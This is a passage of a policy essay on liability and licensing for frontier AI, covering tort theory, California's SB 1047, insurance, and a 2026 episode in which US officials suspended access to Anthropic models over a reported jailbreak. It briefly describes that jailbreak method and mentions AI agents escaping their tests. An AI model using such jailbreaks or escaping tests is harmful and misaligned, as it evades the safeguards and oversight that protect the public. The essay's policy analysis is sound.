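Opponents of AI licensing disagree about liability, which is surprising because classical liberals have usually preferred courts to regulators. A court hears evidence and orders payment to the victim after someone is harmed, so nobody needs permission to try something new. Yet Anjney Midha, then a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, asked for "zero liability at the model layer" in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024). His rule would be more lenient towards AI developers than current law is towards makers of ordinary products such as ladders.

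### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

Under negligence, people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. Suppose a developer skips a $1 million test that would have removed a 1% chance of $500 million of damage. The developer is negligent because the test cost less than the $5 million expected loss it would have spared other people. California already has a general duty of ordinary care, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) notes, and victims don't need an AI statute to rely on it.

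Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it even if they took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

Product liability covers companies that make or sell defective goods. A product may be defective because the factory made it wrongly, because its design is unreasonably dangerous or because it lacks a necessary warning. A bottler is liable for a defective bottle that explodes, even if the factory was careful. For design defects, many courts ask whether the maker could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether the maker was negligent.

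It isn't clear that an AI model is a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability does not cover the ideas in a book.

AI also involves a chain of parties, in which a developer trains the model, a deployer builds it into a service, and a user gives it a task. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada, as the deployer of a chatbot on its website, to compensate a passenger after the chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline had not intended to mislead him.

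If the user commits a deliberate crime, the developer can argue that the crime broke the link between its carelessness and the harm. Courts are less likely to accept this argument when the crime was a danger the developer should have guarded against. In the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI was both developer and user, so it would be responsible even under the principle that the user should pay.

### What Epstein's theory implies

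The best-known libertarian theory of liability is stricter than current law. Richard Epstein, an American law professor, argued in *A theory of strict liability* (1973) that someone who harms a stranger should normally pay, whether or not he took reasonable care. He thought negligence law let people impose losses on others whenever a court considered the risk worthwhile. On his view, a shipowner who damages a dock to save his ship in a storm should pay for the damage, even if tying up there was the sensible choice. The Cato Institute published the theory as a book in 1980.

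Joshua Getzler's *Richard Epstein, strict liability, and the history of torts* finds that later research on the older common law still supports Epstein's case for strict liability. In 1980 the economist Mario Rizzo also preferred strict liability to negligence because, according to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, he thought technological change was too uncertain for courts to aim at efficient results.

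Rizzo's reasoning applies Hayek's doubts about planners to judges. A jury that decides whether a model's design was reasonable has to weigh the model's dangers against all its uses, much as a licensing office would. Under strict liability, the jury mainly has to decide who caused the harm. Someone who distrusts juries to do this weighing could therefore favour strict liability over no liability.

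Epstein would apply a different rule when the parties have a contract. He would generally let a company sell a service cheaply on condition that the customer gives up the right to sue, though modern courts often refuse to enforce such terms after a personal injury. The distinction suits AI fairly well, because a customer who gets bad tax advice from a chatbot has accepted its terms of service, while the victims of an engineered epidemic have not agreed to any terms.

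Epstein's theory is harder to apply to causation. He counts a person as the cause of harm if that person uses force on the victim, frightens or compels someone, or creates a dangerous condition that leads to the harm. A developer whose model helps a terrorist fits only the last description, and only if the model resembles explosives left where anyone could take them. That comparison is plausible for a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, but not for one that drafts a fraudulent email. In *Toward a General Theory of Tort Law*, Epstein later defended his approach to causation as workable.

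He returned to new technology in *Liability Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). According to its subtitle, traditional legal relations encourage innovation. Causation is simpler with autonomous vehicles because the car itself hits the pedestrian. An AI agent that breaks into a network without being instructed to is more like the car than the explosives.

### SB 1047's duties and penalties

California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, relied mainly on negligence. Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer who wanted to train a model above the bill's thresholds for computation and cost would first have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut down the copies the developer controlled, and write a safety protocol.

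Before using or releasing the model, the developer also had to:

- assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm"
- record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them
- take reasonable care to install safeguards

The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and send the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance.

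The bill's definition of critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

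Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking these rules. If the violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, those maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million. A court could also award damages, including punitive damages, and order the developer to change its conduct.

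These penalties were small compared with the harms the bill addressed, so the damages would have mattered much more. Courts judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether it followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. The bill also voided contracts that shifted this liability to customers, and let courts disregard company structures designed to avoid paying.

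### The campaign against SB 1047

Andreessen Horowitz launched stopsb1047.com, a website with a form letter Californians could send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, organised a letter warning that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not realised how toxic the division was.

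The bill changed during the campaign, so a claim can be right about one version and wrong about another. The table compares Andreessen Horowitz's main claims with the version that Assembly members considered in June and with the final text:

| Claim | Version of June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must prove that nobody could use their models for certain attacks | Wrong: the standard was "reasonable assurance", short of certainty | Wrong: the standard was reasonable care |
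| Developers answer for any misuse, even of altered copies | Wrong about "any", largely right about altered copies | Wrong about "any", partly right about altered copies |
| Executives risk prison for perjury | Right only if they knowingly lie in a certificate | Wrong: no perjury clause |
| The bill creates new civil liability | Right | Right |
| Shutdown duties cover models outside the developer's control | Right on a literal reading | Wrong |

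Midha's claim about proof may come from an earlier draft of SB 1047, which let developers escape most of its duties by certifying before training that a model would not be dangerous. The certificate was optional, but the California Chamber of Commerce called it a catch-22 because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), prepared for a hearing on 18 June, proposed removing the certificate. The firm published Midha's interview the next day. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* stresses that the final bill required developers only to take reasonable care, not to prove a model safe.

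Midha also compared the bill to making carmakers pay for every accident involving a modified car. That was an exaggeration, because the bill covered only extreme harms. But he had a point about modification, since the original developer remained responsible for copies that others fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the computation that made a model subject to the bill.

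The committee itself doubted that developers could guarantee the safety of such copies. It cited OpenAI's estimate that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens. Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The final text required only reasonable care, without explaining what that meant for an open model whose safeguards strangers can remove cheaply. This uncertainty was a serious problem for open developers, because a court might have decided that they should never have released the model.

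In its 2 August letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) made almost the opposite complaint, that anyone who changed a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. But if a start-up made small changes, the duties would have stayed with the original developer.

Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger argument about perjury, since the bill then required executives to certify under penalty of perjury how much harm their models might cause. In his reply to the two firms, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener pointed out that perjury requires a deliberate lie. Y Combinator's warning about jail was therefore false. Andreessen Horowitz accepted that a perjurer must know the relevant facts, but claimed that an executive might be prosecuted for omitting a dire consequence, however unlikely.

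Critics had better arguments against the perjury clause. Lengerich, one of the start-ups' representatives, told Bloomberg Law (*AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*) that perjury makes sense for statements about the past but not for forecasts. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would fill the certificates with every conceivable risk, making them less informative. The legislature removed the clause in August. Lovely's *Lies and deception* calls the firm's campaign as misleading as it gets, which is too harsh a description of the letter's section on perjury.

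Each side described only part of the law on civil liability. Wiener argued, in his reply and in an interview with Lawfare (2024), that developers already faced much broader liability because anyone they harmed could sue under ordinary law. The firm answered that contracts between developers and users bar many claims for purely financial loss. That may be true of customers, but a contract does not protect a developer from a claim by an injured stranger who never signed one.

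Wiener also said that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, but both versions of the bill allowed action over an imminent threat to public safety. The bill added to existing law without replacing any of it, so Andreessen Horowitz was right that it created new liability, though only for a small group of developers.

### The case for leaving developers out

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm, because a developer cannot foresee or block every dangerous use. This argument is more persuasive for fraud than for engineered pathogens. To stop a fraudulent email, a developer might have to monitor millions of ordinary conversations, while the recipient's bank can check a suspicious payment. But making one model refuse to help engineer a pathogen is probably easier than watching everyone who might use the model.

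Open models raise a different problem, because a developer that publishes its weights for free has no subscribers to help cover claims. A company with a million subscribers can cover $50 million of expected claims by charging each of them $50 more a year. Without that income, even modest liability could persuade developers of open models to stop publishing capable ones. That would be a real loss for researchers and start-ups, but it would still be the right outcome if the expected harm exceeded the benefits.

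Opponents also worry that juries would second-guess developers' designs, a concern Ball shares. After a disaster, the missing safeguard looks obvious, but beforehand the developer may have had to choose among hundreds. To avoid liability, developers could make their models refuse many harmless requests.

The best evidence for these worries comes from medical implants. In the 1980s an American company called Vitek made jaw implants partly from Teflon, which DuPont sold for many industrial uses. The implants failed and Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont. DuPont won most of the cases, but at great expense, and it and other suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo estimated in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* that patenting of implants fell by roughly a third compared with other medical devices. Congress gave such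 suppliers legal protection in 1998.

Frontier developers could also end up paying for a bankrupt deployer's mistakes, and might refuse to supply risky but valuable fields such as medicine. But DuPont sold a raw material and had no control over Vitek's implants. A frontier developer trains its model to respond in particular ways and often runs it on its own computers. The developer can therefore prevent many more of the harms that customers might cause.

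### Opponents of licensing who favour lawsuits

Some free-market writers would rather address AI harms through the courts than through a licensing agency. Lyons argues that lawsuits make companies answer for harm and reveal which capabilities, designs and uses cause injuries, so companies can develop industry standards from experience. He admits this is slower and messier than licensing, but expects it to adapt better as technology changes. Sacks also relied on product liability when he attacked Amodei's proposals.

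Lawsuits provide such information only if the public learns what happened. Many end in private settlements, so other companies may never see the evidence. Lawsuits also provide very little information about disasters that have not happened. Lyons's approach is therefore most useful for harms that are common and fairly small, such as those caused by a chatbot's dangerous medical advice.

It is still more complete than Midha's. If developers need no permission beforehand and are not liable for harm, the victim of a careless developer can sue only the person who misused the model, who may be abroad or have no money. Midha would spend more on defence and law enforcement, which might prevent some attacks but would not make developers take care.

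### When a company cannot pay for the harm

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about their risks than officials do. Liability is also often cheaper to run, because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for all the harm they cause or might escape a lawsuit. Frontier AI is a hard case because developers know far more about their models than officials do but could not pay for the worst disasters.

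Liability deters a company less when the harm it could cause exceeds what it owns, because it cannot lose more than it has. Shavell examined this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), and Ball's argument for regulating catastrophic risk also rests on it. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company's expected payment is only $0.5 billion, so it has no financial reason to buy a $1 billion safeguard that would remove the danger. It would also have a financial reason to release the model for a $2 billion profit, even though the expected harm is larger.

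For such a company, negligence can work better than Epstein's strict liability. Suppose a cheaper safeguard costs $0.3 billion and halves the chance of disaster. The table shows the company's choice, assuming that a court would treat this safeguard as reasonable care:

| Rule | Expected payment without the safeguard | Expected payment with it | Saving | Does the company buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
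| Strict liability | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion | No |
| Negligence | $0.5 billion | Nothing | $0.5 billion | Yes |

Under negligence, the company isn't liable if it has taken reasonable care, so it has more to gain from the safeguard. But this depends on the court knowing which safeguards were reasonable, which Rizzo doubted. The victims would also receive nothing if the disaster happened anyway.

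### Insurance and near misses

Requiring developers to buy insurance could narrow the gap. If the company in the example had to carry $100 billion of cover, victims could collect up to $150 billion, and the expected payment would rise to $1.5 billion. The $1 billion safeguard would then be worth buying, provided the insurer could see that it worked and reduced the premium. Otherwise, the company would pay the same premium whether or not it was careful.

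Insurers may not be willing or able to provide so much cover. American property and casualty insurers hold roughly $1 trillion of surplus, which must also cover hurricanes, fires and everything else they insure. Several insurers asked regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on.

The American nuclear industry shows the value and the limits of this approach. Under a system that Congress created in 1957, reactor operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that level. Losses above the cap would remain uncovered unless Congress paid for them.

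Compulsory insurance can also work like a licence. If a developer may not launch a model without cover and only two insurers offer it, those insurers decide which models reach the public. They would have a better reason than officials to be accurate, because they lose money if they approve a dangerous model and lose business if they reject a safe one. Opponents of licensing might reasonably prefer insurers to officials, but this would not be permissionless innovation, because developers would still need an insurer's approval.

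In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making developers pay punitive damages when an accident does limited harm but could easily have been much worse. Courts normally use such damages to punish malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would use them to charge developers in advance for disasters that nobody could pay for afterwards. He also supports compulsory insurance and strict liability for unusually dangerous AI.

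In the example, $450 billion of the possible harm would go unpaid, and a 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $4.5 billion. Suppose the same weakness has a 20% chance of causing a small accident first. To add $4.5 billion to the company's expected costs, a court would have to award $22.5 billion after each small accident ($4.5 billion divided by 20%). The company could pay that. If the chance of a small accident were only 5%, the award would have to be $90 billion, which would bankrupt the company.

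The proposal would therefore work best for dangers that produce frequent warnings, such as agents that escape their tests, and badly for an engineered epidemic that came without warning. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and the size of the award would depend heavily on that estimate. Developers would have a strong reason to hide their near misses, so the law would need to make them report incidents.

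American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be lawful. If the small accident did $100 million of damage, the award in the example would be 225 times that amount. Weil's approach would probably need a new statute, and even then the courts might reject such awards.

### Rulings and bills

American courts have begun to apply existing law to chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself proceed with most of her lawsuit against Character Technologies. The judge treated the company's chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also let claims continue against Google, which the mother accused of supplying part of the technology. The companies agreed to settle in January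 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

In the same month as the Florida ruling, a judge in Georgia ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against him. One reason was that Walters had not shown negligence by OpenAI, which had warned users that the system made mistakes. Existing law does not make developers pay for every error, contrary to some opponents' fears, but neither case concerned a catastrophe or a criminal user.

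Two bills in Congress would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims and government lawyers sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings, among other claims. Developers could not use their terms of service to escape this liability. Deployers could also be liable if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it.

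Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems to serve clients. To qualify for this safe harbour, developers would have to publish information about how the systems work and where they fail. Reckless developers would get no protection, and professionals would remain responsible for their own work.

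The RISE Act's bargain is sensible where a professional can check the model's answer, though a patient might lose compensation if neither the doctor nor the developer was negligent. The Act does little about frontier risks, because a terrorist would use a model without a licensed professional involved. Even a safe harbour that covered catastrophes would be worth at most $0.5 billion to the $50 billion company in the earlier example, so the company would not spend $1 billion to qualify.

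Neither bill has become law. The AI LEAD Act tests the claim of free-market writers that existing law is enough. Thierer, of the R Street Institute, told Congress that the law on defective products already covers AI, and Huddleston's first principle for Cato is to check existing regulation before adding more. Both positions are compatible with opposing a new federal right to sue, but they depend partly on courts treating AI as a product. Castro's comparison with publishing might encourage courts to treat a model like the mushroom encyclopedia instead. If they did, some of the protection Thierer relies on would disappear unless Congress restored it.

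## Government power to block a model's release

If an AI model is like a book, as Castro's comparison with publishing suggests, an official who must approve it before release is like a censor. Opponents of licensing also warn that such an official could extract favours from developers, punish the government's critics and influence what models say. In 2026 the federal government held back several frontier models without any licensing law, so there is now some evidence to test this warning against.

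### What officials could ask for

A developer can't start recovering the cost of a model until customers can use it. An official who can delay the launch therefore has leverage, and may never need to refuse permission. The James Madison Institute argues that an administration could use this leverage to extract concessions from developers. The first might be a sensible security measure, but later ones could restrict speech.

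The Federal Communications Commission licenses American television stations. In September 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, publicly threatened action over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC took his programme off the air for several days without the commission having to revoke a licence. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, critics of AI vetting fear something similar, such as an administration blocking models it considers "woke" or demanding unrelated favours.

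The Cato Institute made this argument in a May 2026 post, which ThinkTankWeekly's *AI Pre-Approval Proposal Could Hand Washington a Kill Switch* (2026) summarises as a warning about regulatory capture, censorship and the use of government power against companies with dissenting views. Cato's example was Anthropic, which had been fighting the Pentagon since February. The company had tried to negotiate the terms for military use of its models on classified systems, and the administration wanted to designate it a "supply chain risk".

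The Cato Institute was worried about government control of AI speech well before these events. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* cites, as an example of private bias, a release of Google's Gemini that many users thought had an ideological slant. Those users could switch to another company's model, but if the government imposed a slant as a condition of release, every approved model would have it.

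China's reviews of AI services show that this can happen. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that DeepSeek's R1 model asks users to "talk about something else" when they mention the Tiananmen Square protests. But Chinese developers cannot ask an independent court to strike down such a condition, so the example shows only what approval can become without legal limits.

Officials would have less leverage over AI companies if the law let them block a model only for a few listed dangers, such as help with making a pathogen. But they could still ask for another test whenever they disliked a company. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, accuses the Food and Drug Administration of ordering extra drug reviews for political reasons, even though Congress has defined the agency's job in detail.

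### From a request to an executive order

The first intervention was only a request. By 1 May the White House had asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Officials feared that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people. They also seemed to worry that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers.

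In raising the second concern, the government was protecting its own supply as a customer, which had little to do with public safety. Opponents of licensing expect officials to seek this kind of side benefit. No law gave the White House power to block the expansion, and Anthropic could in theory have refused. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

In the first week of May, the New York Times reported that President Trump was considering a government veto over new models. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) objected that the same approach had held back promising medicines. The Times also reported that Britain had such a system, but Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that British testing is entirely voluntary. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Rapid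 Response*, discussed the executive branch's lack of clear legal authority to require vetting.

The administration soon retreated from the veto. On 21 May it also postponed a milder order, although it had already invited AI executives to the signing, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). In *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee* (2026), Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, complained of whiplash and noted that the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's model from its computers while the National Security Agency (NSA) was installing it on classified networks.

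Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14. The final order allowed 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The official text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary process:

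1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the head of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

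The 30 days cover only the first stage. The order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with trusted partners before the public can use it.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit. This does not forbid mandatory licensing, although Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, says that the order does. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, and a third prevents companies from using the order to sue the government.

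Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group sceptical of regulation, foresaw part of the danger that day. His *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) praised the order for rejecting licensing but warned that classified benchmarks could turn voluntary review into de facto gatekeeping. He feared that future administrations would gain too much leverage over developers. Ten days later, the current administration used export controls instead of the review process.

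### Eighteen days without Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, because American law can treat sharing controlled technology with them as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it disabled both models for everyone late that evening (Kahn, 2026).

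The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials told the company verbally about a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The company said this had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

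Anthropic also said that American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government did not publish the evidence that would let outsiders check the company's claims.

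Anthropic accepts that nobody can yet prevent every jailbreak, and argues that developers could therefore release almost nothing if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model. This argument depends less on the disputed facts than its others do, and it is a good reason to reject such a standard. But the government never explained what standard it applied, so nobody can say whether it was this one.

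Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and it did not ask for immunity from government orders.

Commerce relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but it did not mention any change for Fable 5 in its letter, according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Both models returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Londoño reports that Fable 5 came back with tighter safeguards and passed more requests to weaker models.

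Lutnick said publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which is how a licensing agency would describe its work. For 18 days the United States had required a licence for a frontier model, but only for access by foreigners, and under a law that Congress wrote to control exports.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman told the public that the "bad news" was a government request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. These details appear in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

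Officials did not order OpenAI to wait, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The same day, Ball concluded in Hyperdimensional that the supposedly voluntary programme was in practice an involuntary pre-approval system.

The administration reportedly completed the testing framework in early August and decided not to publish it. In the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026), Londoño asks how secret tests with secret results could reassure anyone that a model is safe, and whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable if the government had approved its model. A public licence would raise the same liability question, because a company could cite the licence as evidence of reasonable care.

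### Worse than an "FDA for AI"?

In July Londoño argued that this informal regime might be worse than the agency free-market writers had feared, one modeled on drug regulation. He still opposes such an agency, but he says Congress would define its powers and it would have to decide on technical grounds linked to specific risks, publish its reasons and let companies appeal. In June the government gave Anthropic no public standard or written analysis, and the company got its models back through private negotiations.

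He is right about predictability. A company can plan for a three-month review, but neither it nor its customers can plan for a letter that removes its main product on a Friday evening. A sudden withdrawal probably also costs more per day than a delayed launch, because businesses already rely on the model.

The informal regime has, however, caused shorter delays than a formal agency might. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, and GPT-5.6's broad launch was delayed by 12 days. The Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft, according to Castro. In the earlier example of a model worth $24 billion a year to its users, an 18-day suspension would cost about $1.2 billion, and a three-month review would cost $6 billion. Someone who mainly fears slower innovation should therefore object less to the events of June than someone who mainly cares about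 the rule of law.

Anthropic had worked with government testers before the launch, so Londoño goes too far when he says the episode showed that companies refusing the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The lesson for other developers may be more discouraging, because cooperating did not protect Anthropic.

The evidence that officials were punishing a critic is mixed. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court, which makes its motives suspect. But it also held back an OpenAI model, even though OpenAI had signed a contract with the Pentagon, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. Nobody has shown that officials asked either company to change what its models say about politics.

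Secrecy makes that last point less reassuring. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not its Democratic counterpart. The Republicans would get the newest models first, and the public might never find out, because nothing in the order would reveal the choice.

The government had a reason to keep a working jailbreak from the public, since publishing it would help attackers. That reason does not justify hiding the standard, and officials could have shown the jailbreak to Anthropic and a judge in private.

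### Against licensing, or against having no law?

The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democratic Party, agrees with much of Cato's diagnosis and also calls the programme voluntary in name only. But it thinks the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to consider letting the executive restrict models temporarily. Officials would have to disclose each restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it.

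Londoño also wants a statute, one that covers only significant risks and places constitutional checks on regulators. Sexton of Third Way goes further than either and would make pre-release vetting compulsory. All three want Congress to act, but they disagree about how much power it should grant.

Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, blames the improvised action over Mythos on legislators who failed to write rules in time. The suspension of Fable 5 soon afterwards fits Ball's warning that the state will intervene no matter what libertarians say.

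But the episode doesn't show that a licence would have been better. The officials who acted in June would also have run the licensing agency, with power over every frontier release instead of a few. Even a careful licensing law would not automatically remove the government's existing powers, so an administration that lost patience with the law could still use export controls. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by making its own emergency procedure the only one for imminent catastrophic risks.

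Libertarians could also support a statute that limits the government without creating a licence. Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that limits on the government's power to punish AI companies are as urgent as limits on the companies. Congress could require written reasons and a quick court hearing before officials apply export controls to a model already on sale. This would address most of what went wrong in June, but it would not help if a company kept selling a truly dangerous model to Americans, because export controls are meant to restrict foreigners' access.

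The AI Kill Switch Act would cover that case. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July after the breach of Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of powerful systems to be able to shut them down, and would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

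Thierer told Reason that the government would be very unlikely to stop a cyber intrusion this way and far more likely to misuse the power. He also expects companies to meet the official standard and stop there instead of competing on safety. The evidence from June on his first point is mixed. Anthropic switched off two models within hours of receiving an order, so a shutdown can be quick when a company runs the model itself. But officials can order a shutdown only after they know about the danger, and it would not affect copies of an open model. Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who could order a shutdown and when.

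Any law that focuses on release also fails to address the risks from internal use that Ball wants to cover. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says in remarks republished by Encode, an AI policy group, that extra barriers to release would prolong the developer's exclusive access to the model. This argument is stronger against a release permit than against a shutdown power that also covers internal use.

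Opponents also fear that voluntary programmes will become compulsory. Liu describes, with approval, one that partly did. A federal standards agency published voluntary cybersecurity guidance in 2014. A 2017 executive order required federal agencies to follow it, and several states later gave companies that followed it some protection from lawsuits. The guidance is still voluntary for most private infrastructure, and President Obama's proposed consumer privacy code, which Liu also describes, never became law. Voluntary rules can therefore stay voluntary for a long time, which makes the speed of events in June unusual.

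### Licences as prior restraints

Opponents of pre-approval also argue that it would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. US courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means stopping speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher examined how this doctrine would apply to AI. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is very worried about advanced AI. Both authors consider licensing sound policy, but they acknowledge that it has legal weaknesses.

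Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. In the classic kind, the government forbids a particular publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. According to Mark and Scher, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They think a scheme to classify AI research would have to pass this test, which would be hard without solid evidence of danger.

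A licence is an administrative prior restraint, because the speaker must get permission first. Courts sometimes allow such systems if they have four safeguards, which come largely from cases about film censors and permits for marches. The table applies them to the June directive and to the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act:

| Safeguard | Directive of 12 June | FRONTIER Act emergency order |
|---|---|---|
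| Clear standard | None published | Imminent catastrophic risk, with a list of harms that count |
| Prompt decision | No deadline | Up to 45 days for a provisional order |
| Review by a court | Very limited, because export law excludes most ordinary challenges | Constitutional claims at first, and a full challenge to a final order |
| Burden of proof on the government | Verbal evidence, given after the order | The Secretary must find that the risk exists |

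If a court treated Fable 5 as protected speech, the directive would look very weak under this test. The FRONTIER Act does much better, though its 45-day wait before a full court challenge may be too long. To survive, a law should probably send disputes to a judge within days.

The government would need fewer safeguards if a court found the rule content-neutral, meaning that it applies regardless of the content of the speech. Officials would then have to show only that the rule served an important interest and did not restrict far more speech than necessary. If the rule were content-based, they would have to show that the interest was compelling and that the rule fit it closely. A test of whether a model gives instructions for making a pathogen could count as content-based, since the examiner has to read the answers.

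Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold a carefully written licence even then. They rely partly on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban people from training foreign terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because the law in that case covered help given to named groups or coordinated with them, and a developer that releases a model to the public isn't working with any terrorist. The Court also stressed that people could still speak independently.

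### Code, weights and output

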